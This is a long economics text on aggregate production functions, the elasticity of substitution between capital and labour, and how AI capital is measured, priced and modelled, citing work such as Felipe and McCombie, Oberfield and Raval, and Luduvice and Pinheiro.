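This looks like a Cobb-Douglas function with technology T, but we have assumed nothing about production. If capital's share of income is steady and T grows smoothly, a regression of output on capital, labour and time will fit almost perfectly, and the coefficients on capital and labour will equal their shares of income. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, derive the same result from growth rates. They conclude that the good fit of aggregate production functions over the past century is no evidence that such functions exist.

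In 1974 the economist Anwar Shaikh invented data on output and capital per worker that spelled out the word HUMBUG when plotted on a graph. He then followed the procedure that Solow had used in 1957 to measure American technical change. He calculated an index of technology using capital's share of income, divided output per worker by that index, and fitted a curve to the result. A Cobb-Douglas function fitted the adjusted HUMBUG data almost perfectly, with a capital coefficient of 0.34.

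Solow replied that he had never meant his procedure as a test of the production function. A real test, he said, would replace T, which he had calculated from the same data, with a simple time trend. When he did this with the HUMBUG data, the regression explained only about half of one per cent of the variation in output per worker. But when Felipe and McCombie applied the same test to Solow's own American data for 1909 to 1949, capital's coefficient was −0.08, not significantly different from zero. They explain that T rises and falls with the business cycle, so a straight trend fits it badly, and that a sufficiently flexible trend would restore the regression's fit. But if a trend is flexible enough to fit any data, neither side can use the fit to tell a production function from an identity.

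In 1987 Solow added that Shaikh's argument would apply equally to a factory that did have a production function, with inputs one could count. Felipe and McCombie answer that one would estimate such a function from the counts alone, without prices, and the regression could then fail. They simulate ten firms in which, measured in physical units, a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by 0.75 per cent and a 1 per cent increase in labour raises it by 0.25 per cent. The firms set prices a third above their labour costs, so wages are 75 per cent of value added. A regression on the money values gives coefficients of 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labour, the reverse of the physical relationship. When they replace the physical quantities with random numbers, the regression on money values still fits very well and gives the same coefficients.

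The critique also applies to production functions in which σ is not 1. J. L. Whiteman used a flexible function to estimate that, in Australian manufacturing, labour's efficiency grew by 3.78 per cent a year and capital's by 0.78 per cent. Over the same period, the real wage grew by 3.76 per cent a year and the rate of profit by 0.78 per cent. If estimates of technical change often just restate the growth of wages and profit rates, that would help explain why estimates of σ depend so much on how a study models technical change.

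Solow was right that the identity does not rule out a production function, because it holds in economies with and without one. For the same reason, economists need evidence other than a good fit to show that one exists.

Similar problems appear in simulations that include AI. In one, firms choose among techniques that use different mixes of physical, intangible and AI capital. AI capital can suddenly lose its market value while remaining usable, for example when a free model matches a proprietary one. A Cobb-Douglas function fits the resulting data almost perfectly, but capital's coefficient can exceed 1 and labour's can be negative, which would mean that hiring workers reduces output. The coefficients also vary greatly between periods, even though the fit stays close. When AI capital loses its value, physical output per worker can rise even as value added per worker falls, because the extra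 capacity pushes prices down.

A simpler version of the simulation, without changes over time, generates economies at random. Under its standard settings, reverse capital deepening occurs almost everywhere, but reswitching is rare. In real input-output tables, by contrast, fewer than 2 per cent of switches between techniques were reversals. The simulated economy violates the conditions for aggregation by design, so it shows that a regression can go wrong in this way, but not how often this happens. Economists would also notice a negative coefficient on labour, whereas the errors in Felipe and McCombie's simulation are harder to detect because the false coefficients match the income shares economists expect.

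### Estimates from individual factories

Oberfield and Raval estimate σ by comparing manufacturing plants in the same industry in places with different wages, rather than by fitting output to inputs. They use American census records of more than 180,000 plants in each census year. If σ at a plant is 0.4 and its local wage is 10 per cent higher, it uses about 4 per cent more capital per worker. Because it also pays each worker 10 per cent more, its ratio of capital costs to labour costs is about 6 per cent lower. Oberfield and Raval can therefore infer σ from how much this ratio varies with local wages. Wage differences between places last for decades, so the plants have had time to adjust.

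High local wages might reflect better technology or more skilled workers, which would distort the comparison. Oberfield and Raval therefore also make estimates using only the part of the wage differences that they can trace to other causes. One is climate, since people accept lower wages to live somewhere pleasant. Another is the nationwide growth of industries outside manufacturing, which raises wages most where those industries employ many people. Both approaches give estimates for plants that are mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

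The accounting identity does not determine this result, because wages and profits add up to value added whether a higher wage raises or lowers capital costs relative to labour costs. Oberfield and Raval also calculate capital costs from records of investment and a required rate of return, rather than counting everything left after wages as capital's income. But they still add up buildings and equipment by value, so their method doesn't solve the aggregation problem. When they leave out buildings, which they could do for 1987 and 1992, the estimates hardly change.

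They estimate σ for all of manufacturing from the responses of plants and their customers, rather than by assuming an aggregate production function. Their estimates are 0.72 for 1987 and 0.54 for 2007. Allowing for plants that open and close gives an average range of 0.35 to 0.65.

Labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) was below 1, capital accumulation alone would have raised that share. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to a shift in demand from labour towards capital, a broad category that includes automation and offshoring. An estimate of σ below 1 does not imply that AI will raise labour's share, because new machines can change the production function as well as add to the capital stock.

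### How σ can cross 1

The σ of an economy differs from the σ of its producers because customers respond to prices too. When wages rise, each producer uses more capital per worker. Products made mainly by machines also become cheaper relative to products made mainly by people, so customers buy more of them. In the simplest case, Oberfield and Raval show that:

σ = (1−h) × σp + h × ε

Here σp is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour within each producer, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between their products. The weight h measures how much producers differ in their use of capital:

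h = (variance of producers' capital shares) ÷ [a × (1−a)]

The variance weights each producer by its spending on capital and labour, and a is capital's share of that spending across all producers. If all producers have the same capital share, h is 0 and only substitution within producers matters. If some use only capital and the rest use only labour, h is 1 and only customers' choices matter.

Suppose two sectors spend equal amounts on capital and labour together, and σp is 0.5 in both. If their capital shares are 30 and 40 per cent, the overall share is 35 per cent, the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and h is 0.0025/0.2275, or about 0.01. If their capital shares are 10 and 90 per cent, the overall share is 50 per cent, the variance is 0.16, and h is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. The economy's σ is then:

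| Capital shares of the two sectors | h | σ if ε = 2 | σ if ε = 0.5 | σ if ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

When ε is 2, capital and labour are gross complements in the first economy and gross substitutes in the second, although no producer finds it easier to replace workers with machines. When ε is 0.5, σ stays at 0.5 however much the sectors differ. Baqaee and Farhi prove more generally that if every elasticity in an economy has the same value, σ has that value too, regardless of who buys from whom. When ε is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for their weak-link tasks, greater differences between sectors lower σ.

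The economy's σ can cross 1 even if nothing changes inside any producer. With capital shares of 10 and 90 per cent in the two sectors and ε still at 2, σ is 0.88 when the automated sector accounts for 5 per cent of spending on capital and labour. If tastes change and the automated sector grows to 10 per cent of that spending, σ rises to 1.09.

American factories have been too similar for σ to exceed 1. With σp at 0.5 and ε at 2, that would require h to be above one third. In 1987, h averaged about 0.1 among plants in the same industry and was below 0.2 in every industry. Between industries, it was 0.07. If almost fully automated firms operated alongside firms staffed by people, h could be much higher, and past estimates of σ would then be a poor guide.

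Whether a higher h would raise σ above 1 depends on whether automated firms are in the same industries as firms that employ people. Oberfield and Raval put ε between 3 and 7 for plants in the same industry in 1987, and at about 1 for the products of different industries. Plants also buy materials, which weakens the effect of wages on their prices and lowers the relevant figure within industries to about 2.9 on average. If automated accountancy firms compete with firms that employ accountants, clients can switch easily, and σ could rise well above 1. If AI instead automates some industries completely and leaves others to people, an ε of 1 would bring σ closer to 1 but never above it. Forecasting the shares therefore requires knowing how readily customers would replace human work with automated products, and estimates of σ for past manufacturing do not measure this.

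The formula also holds only for small changes in wages and rentals. As capital accumulates, producers' capital shares and sizes change, and so does h. A forecaster who applies today's σ to a tenfold rise in capital per worker must assume these changes cancel out.

### Equipment, software and computing power

With three or more inputs, there is no longer a single σ, even for a small change. Baqaee and Farhi consider an economy with capital, skilled workers and unskilled workers. Suppose all producers are alike, capital and skilled workers earn equal amounts, the elasticity between capital and skilled workers is 0.5, and the elasticity between these two together and unskilled workers is 1.5. The elasticity between capital and unskilled workers is then 1.5 when the unskilled wage changes but 1.0 when the rental on capital changes. The two elasticities differ because cheaper capital leads firms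 to use more capital per skilled worker, while a change in the unskilled wage does not.

Different kinds of capital can also have elasticities on opposite sides of 1. *Is Software Eating the World?*, by Aum and Shin, uses data on Korean firms and workplaces to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between equipment and labour and 1.6 between software and labour (0.5 and 1.7 in the 2022 draft). Labour is thus much easier to replace with software than with equipment, so the two kinds of capital do not meet Baqaee and Farhi's condition for merging inputs.

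Aum and Shin calculate that the rise of software explains two thirds of the fall in labour's share of income in Korea between 1990 and 2018. Half of this effect comes from firms replacing workers with software and half from higher markups of prices over costs. Cheaper equipment had little effect on labour's share. An economist who estimated a single elasticity of substitution between labour and all Korean capital would get a number that depended on software's share of that capital, so the estimate would change as firms bought more software.

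Software is a closer precedent for AI than lathes are, but most software in use before 2018 could do only a narrow set of office tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that the capital variable K combines too many types of capital for its elasticity of substitution with labour to be informative about AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that estimates from American plants concern traditional capital, although its results depend mainly on the elasticity between AI and labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) assumes that the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1. In its production function, more AI can then raise or lower labour's marginal product, depending on how far above 1 the elasticity is.

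Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, provide a first estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and the work of researchers. The estimate bears on whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. In their main model, compute and research work are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is close to zero, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to settle which model is right, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

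## What AI capital consists of and how it is measured

Economists need to know the quantity or price of AI capital to estimate how easily AI replaces labour, but national accounts list neither. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that statisticians record AI inside broader categories, such as computer equipment, software, and research and development (R&D), and that the largest companies do not publish separate accounts for their AI business.

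### The parts of AI capital

AI capital includes very different things:

| Component | How long it lasts | Cheap to copy? | Counted as investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Owners write them off over five or six years, which some investors think is too long | No | Yes, as equipment |
| Data-centre buildings | Decades | No | Yes, as structures |
| Power supply | Mostly decades | No | Yes, by the data centre or the electricity company; electricity itself is a running cost |
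| Trained models | They never wear out, but developers withdraw them after about 16 months | Yes | In principle, as software or R&D |
| Data | They do not wear out, but their value can change quickly | Yes | In principle, under the 2025 international standards |
| Reorganisation of firms | As long as the new methods remain useful | No | Mostly not |

Physical equipment is the easiest part of AI capital to observe. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Carpinelli and colleagues find that the boom has added less to GDP than to investment because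 much of the hardware is imported. Imported hardware still adds as much to the American capital stock as hardware made in the United States.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its answers don't change as it ages. It loses value only because better models appear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a few characters of code. The typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96 per cent within a year. By comparison, American statisticians assume that software loses 33 to 55 per cent of its value a year.

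Data can gain value as well as lose it. A set of documents that had little use in 2018 may become very valuable once models can learn from it, then lose that value if developers can generate equally good data artificially. Statisticians who value data at its collection cost will miss both changes.

The last row of the table comes from a draft paper by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), which has the same main title as Aum and Shin's, *Is Software Eating the World?* Before a firm benefits from AI, it usually has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. Most of the cost is wages for ordinary working hours, so official statistics treat it as a current expense, even though the new procedures last for years.

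Bontadini and colleagues also divide the AI industry into five layers, with estimates of worldwide revenue in 2025:

| Layer | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants | $19 billion |
| Paid access to models for developers | $20 billion |
| Tools for building and running AI systems | $6.4 billion |
| Cloud computing for AI | $27 billion |
| AI chips | $180 billion |

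The first four layers add up to $72 billion, and they project that this will reach about $1.9 trillion by 2035. They leave chips out of the total to avoid counting hardware twice. The total depends heavily on what is counted. In the policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI production at about $250 billion in 2025 for the United States alone. Their method also covers the training and research that AI companies do for their own use rather than for sale.

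### User cost

The simple formula for user cost given earlier, purchase price × (return + wear), assumes that the price of new machines stays the same. Suppose a company buys a machine for a price P, uses it for a year and then sells it. The company gives up a return, r, on its money, and ageing makes the machine worth a fraction d less than a new one. Meanwhile, the price of an equally good new machine may fall by a fraction π, which pulls down the value of old machines too. The user cost is therefore:

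user cost = P × (r + d + π)

Chips worth $100 cost $55 a year to use if the required return is 5 per cent, depreciation is 20 per cent and their price falls by 30 per cent a year. A $100 share of a building costs $8 a year to use if the required return is the same, depreciation is 3 per cent and the price is stable.

The sum is exact for rates at a point in time. Over a whole year it overstates the cost somewhat, because the price decline applies only to the value that remains after ageing. After a year the chips would be worth 0.8 × 0.7 × $100 = $56, so the company would have lost $44 in value and $5 in forgone return, or $49 in all.

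Obsolescence should not be counted twice. If π measures the falling price of chips of a given quality, it already includes the value an old chip loses when a better one comes out, so the depreciation rate d should cover only ageing. Company accounts usually combine obsolescence and ageing in a single depreciation charge.

Bontadini and colleagues print the formula with π subtracted, but it should be added, because they define π as the rate at which AI capital becomes cheaper relative to what its users sell. Their footnote starts from the standard expression, which gives a plus sign once their definitions are inserted. With a minus sign, using the chips above would cost 5 + 20 − 30 = −$5 a year, as if their owner profited from the fall in their price. The confusion may arise because falling prices do make AI cheaper to use over time. A year later, equally good new chips cost $70, and using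 them for a year costs 55 per cent of that, or $38.50. But the faster the price is falling, the more it costs to own chips bought at today's price. The wrong sign does not affect their price index, which they calculate from the prices AI companies post.

The formula is harder to apply to trained models because a version's share of revenue can fall much faster than its revenue. The market that Zhang and colleagues studied grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later had lost only 8 per cent of its revenue. They calculate that the loss would have been 67 to 78 per cent if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue. If a version's value fell as fast as its share of revenue, its first year of use would cost about as much as the version itself. But the shares come from buyers who can switch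 easily, and companies that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly.

Part of what a developer learns from making one version carries over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses value at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year (roughly 40 to 50 per cent), compared with 3.2 log points for the versions. A statistician measuring AI capital would therefore need to know how much a developer spends on each, and no developer publishes the split.

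### Weighting capital by its services

Adding chips and buildings by market value gives a dollar of each the same weight, even though a dollar of chips provides almost seven times as much service in a year. Suppose a company has $100 million of chips and $100 million of buildings, with the user costs above. If it replaces $50 million of the buildings with chips, the value of its capital is still $200 million, but the yearly services rise by 37 per cent, from $63 million to $86.5 million.

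Productivity statisticians therefore calculate an index of capital services. They first estimate the stock of each kind of asset by adding each year's purchases, corrected for price changes, to what remains of earlier ones:

stock this year = purchases + (1 − d) × last year's stock

They then average the growth rates of these stocks, weighting each by its share of total user cost:

growth of capital services = sum of (share of user cost × growth of stock)

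In the example, chips account for 55/63, or 87 per cent, of user cost before the change. If the stock of chips grows by 50 per cent and the stock of buildings by 2 per cent, capital measured by value grows by 26 per cent, while the services index grows by 44 per cent. For changes this large, statisticians use logarithmic growth rates and average the two years' weights.

User costs are suitable weights because they match marginal products under competition. Statisticians recalculate the weights every year, so the index doesn't need Hicks's condition that relative user costs stay fixed. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2025) separates the price of a new asset from its rental price, and software from tangible capital. It attributes half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to the production and use of software, an estimate that a total based on market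 value could not support.

The index solves only part of the aggregation problem, because it still depends on the rate of profit, though less than a sum of values does. Raising the required return from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the weight of chips from 87 to 82 per cent. The weight also depends on the price changes owners expect. With an expected price decline of 10 per cent instead of 30, it would be 81 per cent.

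The index measures what capital contributes to output, not how it affects wages, as the earlier example with buildings and tools (B) and machines that replace workers (M) showed.

### AI that firms rent

The index also requires knowing which firms use the capital, but most firms rent AI instead of owning it. Suppose a law firm earns $10 million in fees, pays $6 million in wages and uses AI that costs $1 million a year. If the firm owns the system, its value added is $10 million and labour's share is 60 per cent. If it buys the same service by subscription, statisticians count the $1 million as an intermediate purchase, like paper. Value added falls to $9 million and labour's share rises to 67 per cent, although the lawyers do the same work.

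The missing $1 million appears in the AI provider's accounts. If we ignore the provider's own staff and purchases, labour's share across both companies is 60 per cent in either case. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that cloud computing mainly makes AI capital look concentrated in the industries that produce it, hiding its spread through those that use it. They call the capital behind these subscriptions "shadow capital".

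Rented AI is counted as its owner's capital, just as a rented office is. This is the right way to measure who owns capital. But an economist who compares industries to see whether AI is replacing workers will undercount AI in the industries that rent it to replace workers.

In American data, the share of income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the software industry. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments to the capital income of other industries, the digital share in those industries is noticeably higher. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud services, so part of the difference comes from services unrelated to AI.

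Under the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, a firm that has a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware and bears the risk of operating it now counts as investing in that hardware. A firm with a software licence of a year or more likewise counts as investing in the software. Neither rule covers pay-per-use access to models, which is how most firms get AI. Bontadini and colleagues add that if a firm uses rented computing to build something durable, such as its own version of a model, statisticians should count the rental cost as part of the firm's investment.

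The total can also be misleading if the provider has market power. Suppose the law firm's $1 million pays for equipment and software with a user cost of $600,000. The other $400,000 is economic rent, which goes to the provider's owners but doesn't correspond to any extra capital. A model that treats all non-wage income as the return on K will therefore overstate what capital produces.

### How quality adjustment determines the size of the stock

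Economists measure the quantity of AI by dividing spending on it by a price, and published price measures differ widely. Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that AI prices fell by about 10 per cent a year when measured this way, but by about 52 per cent after adjusting for quality. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gap arises because developers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale, and progress comes from new models that do more for the same money. Their quality-adjusted index falls by 71 per cent a year.

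Bontadini and colleagues find that, across 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, the posted price of a token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, fell by 24.5 per cent a year. To adjust for quality, they divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and get a decline of 38.5 per cent a year. Because there are so few releases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted decline is wide, from 14 to 56 per cent.

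Dividing by the score is also questionable because the zero of the scale is a convention. One model scores 130 on the index and another scores 150, so the calculation treats the second as about 15 per cent better. If the index's designers had subtracted 100 from every score, the models would have 30 and 50, and the second would count as 67 per cent better.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) avoid this problem by tracking the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An independent estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) is somewhat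 lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year.

The choice between these measures greatly affects both the measured growth of AI and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year while wages and the total wage bill stay the same. The third column below shows how much the quantity of AI has grown under each measure. The last column shows the σ implied if all of the extra spending is due to cheaper AI, given that the ratio of AI's income to labour's is proportional to the wage divided by the price of AI, raised to the power σ − 1.

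| Price measure | Yearly fall in price | Quantity of AI multiplied by | Inferred σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same models over time (Zhu) | 10% | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Posted token prices (Bontadini and colleagues) | 24.5% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Adjusted for capability (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 52% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 6.9 | 1.6 |
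| Fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 26 | 1.3 |

The last column shows that the same spending and wage data can imply almost any σ above 1. Its values can't serve as estimates, because spending on AI has also risen as models have become able to do new kinds of work.

If the price of a given AI capability fell 13-fold each year, companies spent the same amount on AI every year, and nothing wore out, the latest year's purchases would make up 12/13, or 92 per cent, of the AI capital stock measured in capability. An error in the latest price index would therefore affect nearly all of the measured stock, while errors in how statisticians count older equipment would have little effect.

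Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and computing capacity by over 200 per cent. Quality-adjusted AI production grew by over 2,000 per cent a year, and better algorithms contributed more to this than either more data centres or better hardware. Chips alone improve much more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 50 per cent a year.

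There are good reasons to doubt that the value of AI to its users rises 13-fold a year per dollar. Benchmarks leave out the checking and correction that real work needs. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the Epoch AI article that some of the price fall may also come from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. Roodman and Bye find that the fall slows with time, from 66 per cent a quarter when AI first reaches a given score to 32 per cent two years later. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Economists who agree on which models are better could therefore still disagree greatly about the quantity of AI.

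The right price also depends on how the AI is used. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text while reasoning. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result if buyers keep moving to stronger models instead of buying last year's ability more cheaply. On OpenRouter, a leading version's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, but its share of translation does not decline. A translation agency satisfied with an old model faces a different price trend from a software company that always needs the newest one, so no single index converts both companies' spending into the same unit of AI.

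### Estimates from older digital capital

Bontadini and colleagues also estimate elasticities of substitution, using data for nine industries in 12 rich countries between 1998 and 2019. They divide inputs into computers and software, other equipment and buildings, other intangible capital such as R&D, and labour. Because there are more than two inputs, they use the Morishima elasticity, which measures how much the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one changes by 1 per cent and firms can adjust all the others.

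Their estimates range from 0.38 to 0.89. An estimate of 0.6 means that when computers and software become 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 6 per cent more of them relative to labour, so they spend less on them relative to wages. If the price kept falling by 10 per cent a year, their simulation implies that labour's share of costs would rise and the share going to computers and software would reach zero within 30 years. It reaches zero because the simulation subtracts the same amount from the share every year. The simulation also assumes a much faster fall in price than the data behind it, in which the recorded price of computers and software fell by only 0.6 per cent a year from 2011 to 2019.

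These results conflict with Aum and Shin's estimated elasticity of 1.6 between software and labour in Korea, though the studies are not directly comparable because one uses data on industries and the other uses data on individual firms and workplaces. Bontadini and colleagues argue that leaving rented AI out of the capital of the firms that use it biases estimates of σ downwards. They also warn that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might push the elasticities above 1.

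### Models that many people use at once

Trained models pose a further difficulty that better prices would not remove, because they are what economists call non-rival. The same model can handle legal work and medical records at the same time if there are enough processors to run it, whereas an hour of a processor's time used for one is unavailable for the other.

In the task models described earlier, automation spreads K over more tasks, so each task gets less of it. This is right for processors, but every task can use the whole of a trained AI model. Including the cost of training in K therefore makes capital look more thinly spread than it is. It would be more accurate to treat the trained model like an improvement in technology, which multiplies the work each processor does.

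Suppose a company doubles its processors and staff and runs the same model on all the processors. If its output doubles, production has constant returns to processors and labour alone. Under perfect competition, paying processors and labour their marginal products then uses up all the output, leaving nothing to pay for training the model. A developer can recover that cost only by charging more than it costs to run the model, which requires some protection from competition. Income from models therefore cannot be the competitive marginal product that capital earns in the basic theory.

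A model can suddenly lose its protection if its developer publishes the weights, as some do. Zhang and colleagues note that several companies may then sell access to the same model. Competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing and electricity. The model's market value can collapse while it remains as useful as before, as in the simulation described earlier, where a free model matched a proprietary one. In an index weighted by user cost, a model that anyone may copy has a weight of zero, however widely it is used.

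## Models that give AI its own factor of production

The most common remedy is to take AI out of K and make it a separate input in the production function. By the conditions described earlier, this works only if everything in each stock affects labour in the same way, which is not true of "all other capital". Economists must also choose which inputs to group AI with, and this choice can determine some of the results before they look at any data.

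### AI grouped with graduates and equipment

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, divide capital into structures, equipment and AI, and workers into those with a college degree and those without. They combine these five inputs in layers, using a CES function for each of the first three:

- T combines graduates and equipment, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.24.
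- S combines T and AI, with an elasticity of 0.89.
- Z combines S and workers without a degree, with an elasticity of 2.7.
- Output is proportional to structures^0.09 × Z^0.86.

They estimated the elasticities from American data for 1963 to 2024. Because 0.89 is below 1, they conclude that AI complements graduates and their equipment, and they find little evidence that AI is broadly replacing skilled workers.

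One price index for AI compares the release prices of AI chips after adjusting for speed, memory and power use. The price of a chip of given quality fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 per cent a year. Applying the index to spending on AI gives a stock of AI capital that grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The spending figures, from Stanford's AI Index, are a weak point because they count money flowing into AI companies, including mergers and share sales, even though one company buying another creates no new chips.

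This series is too short for estimating elasticities, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used official figures for computers and peripherals. Their estimated elasticity of 0.89 is therefore for computers of every kind. It also depends heavily on the history of the labour market. The estimate hardly changed when they dropped any one of the conditions specific to AI, but it moved to the edge of the range they allowed when they dropped any one of the conditions on relative wages, labour's share or output. The elasticity stayed below 1 in all 1,500 of their resampled datasets, although they started each search below 1.

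### What the grouping assumes

In this formula, AI affects graduates and equipment only through T, the combination of the two, so more AI must change the marginal products of both by the same percentage. Whatever the data, estimates based on the formula cannot show AI replacing accountants while making their office equipment more valuable. That pattern occurs in the earlier example with buildings and tools (B) and machines that replace workers (M).

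The formula also prevents AI from directly replacing workers without a degree, as it might in call centres or taxis. Luduvice and Pinheiro start from a more general function that allows this, but remove the direct link between AI and these workers before estimating. They follow a well-known study from 2000, which found no separate role for equipment in the work of less educated people. That finding predates modern AI, and they acknowledge that restoring the link would change their result that these workers are largely insulated from AI.

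If the other inputs stay the same, the formula with the estimated values implies that more AI always raises the wages of workers without a degree. It also implies that more AI raises graduates' wages unless the elasticity between AI and T is above 2.7. The finding that this elasticity is 0.89 therefore matters less than it seems, since graduates would also gain if it were 1.5. They gain mainly because the formula puts AI in their group and makes that group easy to substitute for other workers.

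Luduvice and Pinheiro use the estimated model to simulate a permanent halving of the price of AI and several taxes on income from AI capital. The government pays out the extra revenue equally to everyone. The last three columns show the gain or loss in welfare as an equivalent permanent change in consumption:

| Change | Output | AI capital | Workers without a degree | Graduates | Business owners |
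|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI price halves | +1.0% | +89% | +0.2% | +1.5% | −0.2% |
| 92% tax on AI income | −1.8% | −63% | +0.4% | −2.2% | −0.7% |
| AI price halves, 92% tax | −0.9% | −31% | +1.1% | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| AI price halves, $12,000 a year for each person | −5.2% | +1% | +3.7% | −4.6% | −8.2% |

An AI tax of 92 per cent raises the most revenue, a rate that can be so high because the tax applies only to income after depreciation. Even so, it increases the payment to each person only from 2.9 to 3.4 per cent of the average worker's income, because AI capital earns little more than 1 per cent of output in the model. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the government would need an AI tax of 84 per cent and a consumption tax of 28 per cent, up from a consumption tax of 6.4 per cent today.

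In another experiment, they double the weight of AI in the formula, as if firms gave it more of the work, and output falls by 1.9 per cent. This result depends on the units of measurement. The weights on AI and T add up to 1, so a larger weight on AI means a smaller weight on T. This change lowers output if the number that measures AI is smaller than the number that measures T, and raises output if it is larger. Counting AI in smaller units makes its number larger, which could turn the fall in output into a gain.

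The model improves on a single K because each kind of capital has its own price, depreciation rate and user cost. But "equipment" still combines lathes with lorries, and "AI" covers every computer in the country, so the aggregation problem remains within each kind of capital. Luduvice and Pinheiro also create another one by treating graduates, equipment and AI as a single input, S, in relation to non-graduate workers.

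### Different rates of adjustment

A separate stock for AI is most useful for questions about timing. *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) uses a growth model with two assets, AI capacity and conventional capital. AI capacity raises productivity and also produces digital services at low cost. After a disturbance, it returns to its normal level with a half-life of about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. A model with a single capital stock and depreciation rate could not capture this difference.

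Rapid obsolescence also makes spending a poor guide to the size of the stock. Suppose a tenth of a company's AI hardware becomes obsolete each quarter. The company must replace that tenth to keep its stock constant, so if it cuts purchases by 10 per cent, the stock shrinks by only 1 per cent that quarter. Rice finds that this helps explain why investment in AI hardware is so volatile even when the stock changes little.

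In Rice's model, a tax on compute of two percentage points reduces the long-run stock of AI by about a fifth. Lowering the quarterly depreciation rate by two percentage points raises welfare as much as a permanent 0.36 per cent increase in consumption would. Both results depend on how long hardware lasts, so a model that applied an average rate of wear to all capital could not produce them. But the improvement is limited to AI, because conventional capital still groups lorries that last a few years with power stations that last for decades.

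Some models separate AI from physical capital but also add the two together. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gives physical capital (k) and AI (a) different roles in production, then adds them into a total, z = k + a, to calculate the growth of capital. This works for tracking savings because a unit of saved output can become either kind. But z could not replace k and a in the production function, since the same z can go with different wages.

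### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, divides capital by its effect on labour. Making any good requires two tasks. Only "traditional" capital can do the first, while either a worker or "advanced" capital can do the second. Workers' advantage over advanced capital is greatest in complex goods, so advanced capital does the second task for the simplest fraction c of goods, and workers do it for the rest.

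If the task that people can do accounts for a fraction ψ of costs, income divides as follows:

- traditional capital receives 1 − ψ
- advanced capital receives ψ × c
- labour receives ψ × (1 − c)

With ψ at one half, labour's share is 40 per cent when c is 0.2 and 10 per cent when c is 0.8. Better traditional capital leaves c and all three shares unchanged, so wages rise in line with output. Better advanced capital raises c, so workers have to concentrate in a shrinking range of goods.

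Susskind then lets people save and invest in advanced capital, which also becomes more productive every year. At the cut-off, hiring a worker costs the same as using advanced capital for the same work:

wage = rental on advanced capital × (worker's productivity ÷ advanced capital's productivity)

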